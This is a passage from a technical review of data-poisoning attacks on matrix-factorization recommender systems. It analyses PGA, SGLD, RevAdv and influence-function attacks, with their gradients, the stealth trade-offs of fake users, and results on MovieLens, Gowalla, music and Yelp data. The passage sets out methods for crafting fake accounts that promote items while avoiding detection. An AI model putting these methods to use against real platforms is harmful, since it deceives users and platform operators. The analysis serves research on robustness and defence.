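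Later authors do not always use "PGA" to mean this algorithm. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) cites the 2016 paper but describes an attack that picks highly rated items as fillers. Such fillers would give the fake users quite different vectors than random fillers would, so a hit ratio reported for PGA depends on which version the experimenters ran.

### The nuclear-norm version

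Li and colleagues also attack a recommender that does not fix the length of the latent vectors in advance. Nuclear-norm minimization looks for a complete table $X$ of predicted ratings, and minimizes

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal E}\left(r_{ui}-X_{ui}\right)^2+2\lambda\|X\|_* .$$

The nuclear norm $\|X\|_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much each of its independent patterns contributes. Penalizing this sum drives many singular values to zero, so a few patterns explain the whole table, much as short vectors limit the number of patterns in ordinary MF. The problem is convex, so training finds the best solution instead of stopping at a worse local optimum.

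The attacker runs the same loop, but the nuclear norm has no derivative at some points, so Li and colleagues replace the zero-derivative conditions with a generalization that covers such functions. They write the solution as $X=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ holds the user patterns, $\Sigma$ the singular values and $V$ the item patterns. They then differentiate the conditions, again treating the real users' part as constant. The resulting formula for an item's vector has the same form as before, except that they add a smoothing constant because the equations may have no solution or infinitely many.

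All items share the singular values, so a filler rating can influence the target's predictions through them, and the fillers receive a gradient even in a pure promotion attack. The size of that gradient is doubtful, though. Li and colleagues give the derivative of the $k$th singular value with respect to a fake rating as $1/(x_{vk}\,y_{jk})$, where $x_{vk}$ and $y_{jk}$ are coordinates of the fake user's and the item's vectors. When every cell of the table has a rating, the exact derivative is the product $x_{vk}\,y_{jk}$. The reciprocal has the right sign but is largest where the true effect is smallest.

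### Fake users that look like real ones

Real people mostly rate popular films rather than random ones, so an operator can spot PGA's fake users by comparing the films they rated with those that real users rated. To avoid detection, Li and colleagues propose a second way to compute the ratings, which balances the utility against resemblance to real users.

They first describe a typical real user with a normal distribution for each item $j$, whose mean $\xi_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ come from the real ratings. They then give every table of fake ratings a probability that falls as the ratings move away from these means and rises with the attacker's utility:

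$$p(F)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_{v,j}\frac{(r_{vj}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\beta\,U\Big).$$

The attacker draws a table from this distribution instead of looking for the single best one. A larger constant $\beta$ gives the attacker's goal more weight, and at $\beta=0$ the fake users are random draws around the real averages.

No one can sample from this distribution directly, because $U$ contains a training run. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does it approximately, with gradient steps that each include a little random noise:

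$$r_{vj}\ \leftarrow\ r_{vj}+\frac{s}{2}\left(-\frac{r_{vj}-\xi_j}{\sigma_j^2}+\beta\frac{\partial U}{\partial r_{vj}}\right)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,s).$$

The first term in the brackets pulls the rating back towards the item's average, and the second pushes it towards the attacker's goal, using the same gradient as PGA. Without the noise, the two would balance at $r_{vj}=\xi_j+\beta\sigma_j^2\,\partial U/\partial r_{vj}$, so the attack moves ratings furthest from the average on items whose real ratings vary a lot. The noise, whose variance matches the step size, keeps the ratings moving around that point, and over many steps they follow the distribution.

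Each fake user has a rating for every item in the catalogue until the end of the optimization. The attacker then keeps the $B$ ratings with the largest absolute values, clips them to the allowed range and deletes the rest. The gradients are therefore computed with fake users unlike the ones that the attacker registers. With 1 percent fake users on MovieLens-20M, the recommender would train on about 37 million fake ratings during the optimization, against 20 million real ones, but the registered fake users would have only 25 ratings each.

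Whether the final selection favours popular films depends on how one reads the formula for an item's average rating. Li and colleagues divide the sum of the item's ratings by the number of all users, including those who never rated it. If a missing rating counts as 0, a film rated 2 by one user in a thousand and unrated by the rest has a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while a film rated 1 by half the users and unrated by the rest has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Films like the first will almost never be among a fake user's 25 largest ratings, so the selection favours popular films, as real users do. If the average covered only the people who rated the film, this effect would disappear.

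When the goal is only promotion, SGLD optimizes the filler ratings no more than PGA does. Their gradient is zero, so only the pull towards the item averages and the noise change them, which makes them random draws from the real users' distribution. This is close to Lam and Riedl's 2004 average attack, which also centres each filler rating on the item's mean. SGLD differs in using a separate variance for each item and in how it chooses which items to keep.

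### What happened on MovieLens

Li and colleagues tested PGA and SGLD on MovieLens-20M, which has 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, after shifting the ratings to a range of $-2$ to 2. For the integrity goal, they picked one film at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8 and gave it a weight of 2. They compared both methods with a "uniform" attack, which gives random ratings to random films.

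They measured the average predicted rating of the target film and the root mean square error (RMSE) on the cells that real users left empty. The RMSE compares predictions after the attack with predictions before it, so, like the availability utility, it measures how much the predictions change. The table lists the six settings they tried with ordinary MF.

| $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | The attacker's goal | Outcome |
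|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move all predictions | PGA moves them most, SGLD slightly less, and both more than uniform |
| 1 | −1 | Move all predictions and lower the target's rating | RMSE slightly lower than with the first goal alone |
| 0 | 1 | Raise the target's rating | PGA and SGLD beat uniform |
| −1 | 1 | Raise the target's rating with a light trace | PGA and SGLD beat uniform |
| 0 | −1 | Lower the target's rating | Average falls from 0.8 to about −0.3 |
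| −1 | −1 | Lower the target's rating with a light trace | Average falls from 0.8 to about −0.1 |

Li and colleagues don't state the fake-user fraction for the figures in the last two rows. A drop of 1.1 points on a four-point scale is large, and the light trace loses only 0.2 of it. A short calculation suggests why the second drop wasn't larger. The availability term includes the target's own empty cells, so the attacker is also penalized for moving the target. If the prediction for one real user shifts by $\delta$, that user contributes $-2\delta-\delta^2$ to the utility, which is greatest at $\delta=-1$. Even an unlimited attacker would then aim for an average of $-0.2$, close to the reported $-0.1$.

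The availability results depend on the number of fake users. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the plots showed little difference between the optimized attacks and the uniform one until fake users reach 10 or even 15 percent, and doubted that an attacker could register that many. On this dataset, 10 percent is 13,800 accounts. If each rates 25 random films, the average film gets about 13 fake ratings compared with 740 real ones, so the content of the fake ratings is unlikely to matter much.

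For the nuclear norm, Li and colleagues cut the data to 1,000 users and 1,700 films because training takes much longer. They report similar behaviour for all the goals. At that size, 10 percent is only 100 fake users, and the test provides little evidence about a full-scale service.

A paired t-test compared the films rated by real and fake users to measure how conspicuous the fake users were. For PGA, the test rejected the hypothesis that the two groups rate the same films (p < 0.05). For SGLD at $\beta=0.6$, the p-value was about 0.7, so the test did not detect a difference. In a separate run with $B=25$, raising $\beta$ lowered the p-value but increased both the RMSE and the target's average rating. SGLD was designed to control this trade-off between stealth and attack strength.

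This is fairly weak evidence that SGLD's fake users are hard to detect. Li and colleagues chose 0.6 because the p-value settles around 0.7 there, so they tuned the attack on the same test they used to judge it. A t-test on which films people rate also wouldn't detect that all the fake users give the same film an extreme rating.

The comparison for promotion has a similar weakness. Uniform fake users rate films at random, so they almost never rate the target. The reviewer who doubted the availability results called this baseline a strawman. A realistic baseline would at least have the fake users rate the item they are meant to promote. Without such a baseline, PGA's advantage could come entirely from giving the target an extreme rating, which attackers were already doing in 2004.

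## What is gained by differentiating through the recommender's training?

PGA holds the fake users' vectors constant when it computes its gradient, so the gradient leaves out any effect of a filler rating on the target. An attacker can restore that effect by differentiating through the whole sequence of training updates. Tang and colleagues did this for weighted MF, and later papers call their attack RevAdv or Rev Attack.

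The data are clicks, so a fake user's row contains only zeros and ones. Instead of maximizing a sum of predicted ratings, the attacker minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{\exp(\hat r_{ut})}{\sum_i\exp(\hat r_{ui})},$$

where $u$ runs over the real users and $t$ is the target. The fraction is close to 1 when the target scores far above every other item, so the loss depends on how the target compares with its competitors. It is still only a stand-in for the hit ratio. The derivative of each user's term with respect to the target's score is the fraction minus 1, which is about $-1$ for anyone whose list the target is far from entering. The attacker therefore pushes about as hard for hopeless cases as for users who are just out of reach.

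### Backwards through the training run

Let $\theta^l$ be all the surrogate's latent vectors after training step $l$, $\hat X$ the table of fake clicks, and $G$ the training loss on real and fake data together. With step size $\alpha$, plain gradient descent repeats

$$\theta^{l}=\theta^{l-1}-\alpha\nabla_\theta G(\theta^{l-1},\hat X).$$

The fake clicks enter every one of these updates. The attacker runs $L$ steps, stores the vectors from each, and computes the attack loss at the end. The derivatives then come from working backwards. If $a_l$ is the derivative of the attack loss with respect to the vectors after step $l$, then

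$$a_L=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^L),\qquad a_{l-1}=\left(I-\alpha\nabla^2_\theta G(\theta^{l-1},\hat X)\right)a_l,$$

$$\nabla_{\hat X}L_{\text{adv}}=-\alpha\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\nabla_{\hat X}\nabla_\theta G(\theta^{l-1},\hat X)\right]^\top a_l .$$

Each term in the sum is the effect of the fake clicks on one update, carried forward to the end of training by $a_l$. The matrix of second derivatives would have about 12 trillion entries for the largest MF model in the paper, but the attacker doesn't need to compute it in full. Automatic differentiation computes only its product with $a_l$, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary training steps. After each gradient, the attacker adjusts the fake clicks and trains the surrogate again.

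If a training step updates all vectors at once, it computes the target's new vector from the fake user's old one. A change in a filler click therefore changes the fake user's vector in one step and the target's vector in the next. An unrolled gradient that spans at least two steps includes this effect, which PGA misses.

Tang and colleagues call this gradient exact, which is true for one training run of $L$ steps from one starting point. The victim's run will start from a different point and may end in a different solution.

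Their criticism of earlier attacks starts from the same chain rule. The gradient is the sum of a partial derivative, which counts only the places where fake data appear directly in the formula for a prediction, and a term that goes through the trained parameters. For MF trained by gradient steps, the partial derivative is zero, because a prediction is an inner product of two vectors and the data don't appear in it. With alternating least squares it is non-zero, because the data appear in the formula for the item vectors, and PGA's shortcut uses only this partial derivative. Combined with the loss above, the shortcut gives the fillers a gradient, but only because they compete with the target for places on the list.

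They also object that every earlier study used the same model as both surrogate and victim. This seems the more important complaint, since a real attacker rarely knows the victim model.

### Memory and truncation

For a surrogate with $m$ parameters, storing the training run takes memory proportional to $Lm$, whereas normal training keeps only the latest parameters. Backpropagating through the run also adds time proportional to $Lm$ to every update of the fake clicks. The paper's largest MF surrogate has about 3.5 million parameters, so storing them for 100 steps would take 1.4 gigabytes. Much more memory is needed if the software also stores each step's predicted scores, because weighted MF has a loss term for each of the 185 million cells, which adds 0.74 gigabytes per step.

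The truncated version stores and sums over only the last $\tau$ steps, which cuts time and memory to $O(\tau m)$. It treats the vectors at the start of this window as if the fake clicks had not affected them. The resulting error depends on how quickly the influence of early steps fades. Going back one step multiplies $a_l$ by $I-\alpha\nabla^2_\theta G$. In a direction where the curvature times $\alpha$ is 0.1, only 12 percent of the influence is left after 20 steps, so little is lost. Where the product is 0.001, 98 percent is left, and truncation discards many terms of nearly full size. Curvature is lowest in directions that few ratings constrain, so with explicit ratings truncation probably hurts the attacker most on items with few ratings. The loss should be smaller for weighted MF, because its empty cells constrain every item's vector.

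Some attacks unroll only one training step. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) trains a neural network to produce the fake users and unrolls only the last step to save time and memory. If each step of an MF surrogate updates all vectors at once, a filler cannot affect the target through the fake user's vector within one step.

Even when truncated, the method can require too many computing resources. Rev Attack ran out of memory when Zhang and colleagues ran it on MIND, a news recommendation dataset. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, lists heavy computation as a general drawback of bilevel attacks.

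More recent work has mostly kept this gradient. The RevAdv successors that *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* compares differ mainly in their attack objectives. The paper's own method computes RevAdv's gradient at slightly shifted surrogate parameters, chosen because the attack works badly there, in the hope that the fake users will then work on more victim models. This adds one backward pass per round and does not make unrolling more efficient or more exact.

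### Retraining instead of differentiating

An attacker can also estimate a derivative without storing anything, by changing the fake ratings a little, retraining, and comparing the results. Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on an oblivious recommender*, use this for an attacker who can fit a copy of the recommender but can't differentiate it. "Oblivious" means that the recommender trains as if no attacker existed. An earlier version, *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018), gives the details for explicit-feedback MF. The attacker draws 64 fake users from a generative adversarial network, a model trained to imitate real users' rating rows. The attacker then splits the table $Z$ of fake ratings into its strongest patterns $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, its leading singular directions, and estimates the gradient of the attack loss $f$ as

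$$\nabla f(Z)\approx\frac1\alpha\sum_{h=1}^{K}\left[f(Z+\alpha Z_h)-f(Z)\right]Z_h .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the test change. Each round needs $K+1$ retrainings, usually with $K=5$, and each starts from the previous solution to save time. Because the recommender retrains for every comparison, the estimate includes the fake data's effect on the trained parameters. Tang and colleagues are therefore wrong to list this attack among those that ignore this effect. The attack's weakness is that the estimate covers only five directions in a table that has 107,648 entries on MovieLens-100K, and all five are patterns already in the table. Apart from rounding and clipping, an update can only strengthen or weaken those patterns.

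The experiments mostly test lowering scores, so they provide little evidence about promoting items. The attack removed the top recommendation from a user's top-10 list for 53 of 55 sampled users. Lowering an item's average score over everyone who hadn't rated it was much harder. Of 29 items, six had their average fall by a full point and another six saw no drop. In one run, some predictions moved by more than 60 points on a five-star scale. This suggests that the recommender's penalty on long vectors, $\lambda=0.001$ with 40 coordinates, was too weak to keep its predictions sensible, which would make it unusually easy to attack.

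### From fractions to clicks

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but a fake user either clicks an item or doesn't. RevAdv treats each entry in the fake users' click data as a continuous number for the gradient step and then projects it back to 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues set an entry to 1 if its updated value is at least 0.2, and to 0 otherwise. They suggest searching for the threshold that gives the strongest attack.

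As published, the algorithm does this in every round, so each gradient step starts from zeros and ones. A single step must raise an empty cell by at least 0.2 to turn it into a click, or lower a click by more than 0.8 to remove it. Smaller changes are lost each round and do not accumulate.

The derivative also poorly estimates the size of a whole click's effect under weighted MF, though it can still rank candidate clicks usefully. In the synthetic test described below, a clicked cell has weight 20 and an empty cell weight 1. If the attacker holds the weight fixed while differentiating, the derivative for an empty cell omits the jump from 1 to 20. For a cell that the model currently scores at 0, a real click then changes the pull on the item's vector by 20 times the predicted amount.

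A threshold also doesn't limit the number of items per fake user, so the attacker might end up with accounts that click hundreds of items. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* keeps each fake user's $N$ highest-scoring items, where $N$ is the average number of items per real user (38 on its MovieLens data). An item can then enter a profile only by replacing another. Profile length also affects the attack's success, since hit ratios in that paper rise and then fall as the allowed length grows from half the real average to four times it.

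With star ratings, the attacker has to round to whole stars. Christakopoulou and Banerjee round inside every evaluation, which guarantees that the attack works with legal ratings but interferes with their gradient estimate. Rounding would erase a test change of $\alpha=0.0001$, the value in their general setup, for almost every entry. Their experiments use values from 50 to 1,000, which move a typical entry by roughly 0.15 to 3 stars. Changes at the upper end are too large to measure a local slope.

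None of these papers reports the hit ratio that the unrounded profiles would have achieved, so the cost of rounding is unknown.

### The synthetic test

Tang and colleagues first compared gradients on artificial data with 900 real users, 300 items and 12 percent of cells filled. The attacker knew the victim model and added 100 fake users, equal to 11 percent of the number of real users. The surrogate and the victim were both weighted MF models with 16 coordinates, trained for 100 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The attacker updated the fake clicks 50 times.

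With all 100 steps unrolled, the target reached an HR@10 of 0.568, while the real users' recommendations hardly changed. Unrolling only the last five steps gave 0.368, about 65 percent of that, using a twentieth of the memory. This is the cleanest evidence that a better gradient produces a better attack on MF, since only the number of unrolled steps differed. The fake-user fraction is high, though, and the catalogue is so small that an average item would already have an HR@10 of 0.033. Without a reported simple-rule attack on these data, the test doesn't show how much of the 0.568 requires a gradient.

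Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a second surrogate, ItemAE, an autoencoder that compresses an item's column of clicks into a short code and reconstructs scores from it. Because the clicks are the network's input, the partial derivative is not zero, and the attacker can skip unrolling. Unrolling many steps produced a significantly stronger attack than the partial derivative alone, but unrolling all 100 was not the best setting. They suspect that a slightly wrong gradient helps the search escape poor local solutions, as noise does in ordinary training. Rounding could also be a reason, because the exact gradient is for the continuous problem, while the attacker is solving the binary one.

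### Gowalla

The real data come from Gowalla, a service where users checked in at places. After filtering, the dataset has 13,100 users and 14,000 venues, and the attacker adds 131 fake users, or 1 percent. The attacker targets five venues, and a hit means at least one of them appears in a user's top 50, which is easier than putting one item into a top-10 list. To save memory, the attacker unrolls only 10 percent of the training steps, so the paper never tests the full gradient on real data.

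The fake users computed against weighted MF were added to the training data of six victim models. The table gives HR@50 in percent for four of them before and after the attack. Mult-VAE is a neural network that encodes a user's whole click history, and ItemCF is an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has clicked.

| Popularity of the target venues | Weighted MF | NeuMF | Mult-VAE | ItemCF |
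|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 percent | 10.14 → 14.05 | 11.77 → 12.54 | 9.57 → 16.82 | 14.98 → 25.54 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 3.45 → 5.90 | 2.87 → 5.77 | 2.25 → 3.71 | 2.18 → 8.07 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.70 → 2.87 | 1.06 → 2.64 | 0.93 → 1.23 | 1.67 → 2.27 |
| Bottom half | 0.05 → 1.83 | 0.18 → 1.75 | 0.25 → 1.14 | 0.69 → 1.94 |

On the other two victims, ItemAE and a model that scores items by distance instead of inner product, the gains were between 0.9 and 4.4 percentage points. The attack helps the target in every case, but it reaches a modest number of additional people. On weighted MF, 131 fake users put a target into the lists of about 510 more real users in the top row and 230 more in the bottom row, or about two to four per fake account.

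Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are much harder to promote, perhaps because their vectors lie further from those of real users. The final hit ratios fit this conclusion, but the gains fit it less well. On NeuMF, the least popular venues gained twice as much as the most popular ones, 1.57 points against 0.77. In relative terms, the unpopular venues gained far more on every model.

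In *Experimental Analysis of Injection Attacks of Various Recommendation Systems using Real Data*, a small replication, Hashimoto and Nobuhara (2021) support some of these figures. They also used Gowalla with 131 fake users and a weighted MF surrogate, and got an HR@50 of 0.139 on weighted MF and 0.238 on ItemCF, close to the top row of the table. They don't give hit ratios before the attack, so the size of the gain is unknown. With ItemAE as the surrogate, the hit ratio on ItemCF was 0.115, below the 0.150 that Tang and colleagues measured for popular venues on ItemCF without any attack.

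RevAdv's fake users also looked fairly ordinary. When the targets were popular, the fake users clicked venues about as popular as those real users clicked. Their vectors formed a cluster in Mult-VAE but not in the weighted MF victim.

### Does the better gradient explain the better attack?

Tang and colleagues compared several ways of computing the fake users on Gowalla, with popular items as targets, and reported the results mostly in words. The random attack sometimes worked but was unstable across victim models. Fake users computed by unrolling weighted MF transferred well to all the victim models.

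The alternating-least-squares shortcut usually did much worse, but the two attacks use different gradients and also train their surrogates with different algorithms, so either difference could explain the gap. The Gowalla test with ItemAE kept the surrogate and its training the same and varied only the number of unrolled steps. In most cases, unrolling 10 percent of the steps did no better than using the partial derivative alone, both on ItemAE itself and on other victims. This is the only real-data comparison that isolates the gradient, and it showed little benefit, though its surrogate isn't MF.

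Comparisons with other attacks are also mixed. Against an MF victim, Zhang and colleagues found that Rev Attack gave unpopular targets an HR@50 of 0.246 percent on Gowalla, compared with 0.148 percent for random fillers and 0.120 percent for the bandwagon attack. The standard deviation of Rev Attack's result was 0.097, about the size of its lead over random fillers. On Yelp, Rev Attack reached 0.153 percent and beat both of these, but another optimized attack reached 0.223 percent. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), RevAdv also beat PGA on weighted MF, with an HR@20 of 0.074 against 0.067.

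For weighted MF, a more accurate gradient clearly helped on synthetic data and probably helped on Gowalla. The evidence for NeuMF is indirect, because Tang and colleagues used it only as a victim and never unrolled its training. Huang and colleagues considered unrolling impractical for deep recommenders, since the attacker might need thousands of rounds of retraining and the randomness of training can outweigh the small changes made in each round. All the comparisons between RevAdv and the shortcut use clicks, so they also don't show how much unrolling would gain on the explicit ratings for which Li and colleagues designed PGA.

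## How do influence functions choose which real users to aim at?

PGA and RevAdv sum their objectives over every real user. Fang and colleagues found that an attacker can leave most of them out. Their attack optimizes each fake user's ratings for only 400 real users, fewer than 5% of the users in either of their datasets. They call it the S-attack, after the set $S$ of those 400 users, and later papers call it TNA. They choose the set with an influence function, which estimates how a trained model's predictions would change if one of its training examples were removed.

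The 400 chosen users are the people whose recommendation lists the attacker tries to get the target item into while working out the fake ratings. The attacker doesn't copy them or take over their accounts. The hit ratio still counts every real user, and most hits can come from outside the set. At a fake-user fraction of 5 percent, the target item appeared in the recommendation lists of about 5,300 people in the music data.

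### A smooth stand-in for the hit ratio

The hit ratio jumps when the target enters somebody's list and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Fang and colleagues replace it with a loss that the attacker minimizes:

$$\mathcal L_S(w_v)=\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g\left(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut}\right)+\eta\|w_v\|_1,\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}.$$

$\Gamma_u$ is user $u$'s current top-10 list, and $w_v$ holds the fake user's ratings, which for now can be any numbers between 0 and $r_{\max}$. The function $g$ is close to 1 when a listed item scores above the target and close to 0 when it scores below. The inner sum therefore roughly counts the listed items that score above the target, from ten when the target scores far below all of them to zero when it ranks first. The last term, with $\eta=0.01$, penalizes large ratings because the fake user can eventually keep only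 $n$ fillers.

The constant $b$ sets how sharply $g$ switches, and Fang and colleagues use 0.01, which is very sharp on a five-star scale. The slope of $g$ is 25 when the target ties with a listed item, 0.66 when it trails by 0.05 stars, and 0.0045 when it trails by 0.1. In practice, the attack aims only at users for whom the target is within about a tenth of a star of something on their list. RevAdv's loss does not distinguish between users in this way. The sharp loss seems better suited to the hit ratio, but it gives the attacker almost no gradient to follow if the target starts far below everyone's list. It also keeps falling after the target has entered a list. Entering lowers the number of listed items above the target from ten to nine, and climbing to the top removes the other nine without adding any hits.

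### One fake user at a time

The attack builds its $m$ fake users in sequence:

1. Choose the 400 influential users. This happens once, before any fake user exists.
2. For the next fake user, minimize $\mathcal L_S$ over its ratings of the whole catalogue, with all the earlier fake users in the training data.
3. Keep the $n$ items with the largest ratings as fillers.
4. Give the target the maximum rating, and draw each filler's rating from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that item's real ratings.
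5. Add the fake user to the data and go back to step 2.

Step 4 discards the ratings from step 2, so the optimization decides only which fillers a fake user rates. Fang and colleagues do this to make the accounts look ordinary to a detector. The result is Lam and Riedl's average attack with selected fillers and a separate variance for each item. Fang and colleagues report no hit ratio for fake users that keep their optimized ratings, so we can't tell how much discarding those ratings weakens the attack.

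Step 2 has another mismatch. The account that the attacker registers has 21 ratings, but during the optimization the fake user has a rating for all 15,442 items in the music data. The training objective treats a 0 as a real rating of zero rather than as a missing one, so the fake user's row has 17 percent as many entries as all the real ratings together.

The gradient in step 2 uses PGA's shortcut, which holds all user vectors constant. Write $z$ for the fake user's vector and $A_j$ for the matrix in item $j$'s formula. For any filler $j$ with a positive rating, the published equations then give

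$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_S}{\partial w_{vj}}=\eta+\sum_{u\in S:\ j\in\Gamma_u} g'\left(\hat r_{uj}-\hat r_{ut}\right)x_u^\top A_j^{-1}z .$$

If item $j$ is on none of the 400 lists, the sum is empty and the rating can only shrink. If it is on some of them, its rating grows only when the sum is negative enough to outweigh $\eta$. That happens when $x_u^\top A_j^{-1}z$ is negative for people who have the item on their lists, in which case a high rating from the fake user lowers the item's score with them. Fang and colleagues don't discuss this, but it means the gradient tends to select fillers that compete with the target and whose scores the fake user can lower. As in PGA, the gradient leaves out the fillers' other effect, which is to move the fake user's own vector.

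The chosen fillers may still help in that second way. Items on the influential users' lists have vectors that score highly with those users, so a fake account that rates several of these items highly probably ends up with a vector similar to theirs. Its five-star rating of the target then raises the target's predicted score for those users. If so, the method works partly through an effect that its gradient leaves out.

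### The influence of one rating

To choose the 400, the attacker trains the recommender on the real data and asks what would happen to the target's predicted ratings if user $k$'s rating of item $j$ disappeared. Retraining for each of 88,639 ratings would take too long, so the influence function uses a derivative. Suppose that rating gets a little extra weight $\zeta$ in the training objective. The trained parameters $\theta^*$ must still make the objective's gradient zero, and differentiating that condition gives $\partial\theta^*/\partial\zeta=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{kj}$, where $\ell_{kj}$ is the rating's own loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective. Each rating has weight $1/|\mathcal E|$, so removing one means setting $\zeta=-1/|\mathcal E|$. The estimated change in user $o$'s predicted rating of the target is

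$$\Phi_{kj\to ot}\approx\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\,\nabla_\theta\hat r_{ot}^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{kj}.$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla\ell_{kj}$, is the gradient of this rating's loss with respect to the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions that few ratings constrain. The remaining factor converts that change into a change in one prediction.

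Fang and colleagues then sum $|\Phi|$, the size of each change, over all real users $o$ to get the influence of one rating, and sum that over everything user $k$ rated to get the user's influence $\pi(k,t)$. Because they sum absolute values, a one-star rating that lowers the target counts as much as a five-star rating that raises it by the same amount. Ratings by the same person add to the total even if their effects cancel, so $\pi$ is an upper bound on the first-order effect of removing that person. $\pi$ is probably also larger for people who have rated a lot.

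A typical target in the music data has only a few ratings, so nearly all of the 400 people in the set have never rated it and can affect its predictions only indirectly. Removing one of a person's ratings shifts that person's vector, and with it their own predicted rating of the target. It also shifts the vector of the item they rated, which in turn shifts other people's vectors. People in the music data have so few ratings that their own vectors may move a good deal. For many members of the set, $\pi$ may therefore mainly measure how sensitive their own prediction is to removing their ratings.

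An influence function measures how important a user is as a source of training data, but the attack needs users who are worth reaching as an audience. Fang and colleagues justify using influence to choose targets by citing earlier findings that models can improve when they drop training examples that contribute little. Those findings are about the data a model learns from, whereas the S-attack drops users from the attacker's loss. The definition of $\pi$ doesn't imply that influential users are easier to reach, and the ablation below is the only evidence Fang and colleagues offer on that question for MF.

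### What the guarantee covers

The influence of a set is the sum of its members' influences, $F(S,t)=\sum_{k\in S}\pi(k,t)$, and the attacker wants the 400 real users with the largest total influence. Fang and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, citing work on how influence spreads through social networks. Their first theorem is that $F$ is submodular, meaning that a user never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Their second theorem is that, as a result, a greedy algorithm that keeps adding the most influential remaining user reaches at least $1-1/e$, about 63 percent, of the best possible total.

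Both theorems are true, but the problem is much easier than they suggest. In a social network, two people may influence the same friends, so a set can be worth less than the sum of its members' values. Here the value of a set is defined as a sum, and each person adds exactly $\pi(k,t)$ to any set. Sorting everyone by $\pi$ and taking the top 400 therefore gives the exact optimum. The greedy algorithm does the same thing, so the 63 percent guarantee is needlessly weak. The guarantee also applies only to $F$, not to the hit ratio.

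The true effect of removing several people need not behave like $F$. In the two-group example, with two A and two B raters and the user vectors held fixed, the influence estimate compares with the exact change as follows.

| Change to the target's ratings | Estimated change in its score with A users | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one A user's rating | −0.022 | −0.033 |
| Remove both A users' ratings | −0.044 | −0.133 |
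| Add four fake users at (1, 0) who rate it 2 | +2.49 | +1.07 |

Removing the first A rating lowers the score by 0.033, and removing the second lowers it by another 0.1. The second removal matters more because by then nothing else pulls the target's vector in that direction. This is the reverse of diminishing returns, so the exact group effect isn't submodular even in this small example.

### Can the estimates at least rank people?

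The S-attack needs only the order of the estimates. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, give some reason to trust the order more than the values. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, removed 1,700 groups of training points from each, retrained, and compared each group's actual effect with the sum of its points' influence estimates. The groups held from 0.25 to 25 percent of the data, and many consisted of similar points, chosen to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The estimates were often far too small, as in the first two rows of the table, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

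Koh and colleagues also construct data on which the influence estimate and a more accurate approximation have opposite signs, and other data on which the estimates rank groups incorrectly even though each group consists of copies of a single point. Influence functions underestimate the effect most when few remaining points lie in the direction of the removed ones. This is the case for an item with six ratings, so influence estimates are probably least reliable for the unpopular items that an attacker is likely to promote.

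A correction that takes little computation can fix part of the problem. The more accurate approximation in Koh and colleagues' paper recomputes the curvature without the removed points, and it is exact when the loss is quadratic. The MF loss for one item is quadratic when the user vectors are fixed, so an attacker could exactly calculate the direct effect of removing the target's raters.

Koh and colleagues tested only convex models, where training has a single best solution, and left other models as an open question. MF isn't convex. Rotating all the user and item vectors together also changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so at a solution the objective is flat along every such rotation and $H$ has no inverse. With 64 coordinates, there are 2,016 independent rotations. An attacker can instead use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the flat directions. This works because neither the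 predictions nor any rating's loss depends on those directions. Fang and colleagues write an ordinary inverse and don't explain how they compute it for a model with 1.55 million parameters. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which isn't true of a run that stops early.

### Influential users, random users and all users

To test the selection, Fang and colleagues ran the attack with three choices of $S$: the 400 most influential users, 400 random users, and all users. In a variant they discuss separately, the attacker keeps all users but weights each user's term in the loss by their share of the total influence, $\pi(k,t)/\sum_u\pi(u,t)$. The table gives HR@10 averaged over ten random targets, for an attacker who knows all the ratings and the model's settings.

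| Dataset | Users in the attacker's loss | 0.3% fake | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 400 random | 0.0141 | 0.0942 | 0.2054 | 0.3511 | 0.5653 |
| Music | All | 0.0498 | 0.1355 | 0.2492 | 0.4015 | 0.5832 |
| Music | 400 influential | 0.0543 | 0.1521 | 0.2567 | 0.4172 | 0.6021 |
| Music | All, weighted by influence | 0.0652 | 0.1543 | 0.2436 | 0.4285 | 0.6087 |
| Yelp | 400 random | 0.0258 | 0.1647 | 0.4173 | 0.4923 | 0.6532 |
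| Yelp | All | 0.0619 | 0.2304 | 0.4323 | 0.5316 | 0.6806 |
| Yelp | 400 influential | 0.0643 | 0.2262 | 0.4415 | 0.5429 | 0.6813 |
| Yelp | All, weighted by influence | 0.0698 | 0.2312 | 0.4498 | 0.5501 | 0.6924 |

Influence clearly gives some help in choosing which users to aim at. When fake users are 0.3 percent of the real ones, aiming at the 400 influential users gives almost four times the hit ratio of aiming at 400 random ones on the music data, and two and a half times on Yelp. The difference shrinks as the attack grows, to about 7 percent on the music data and 4 percent on Yelp when fake users are 5 percent of the real ones.

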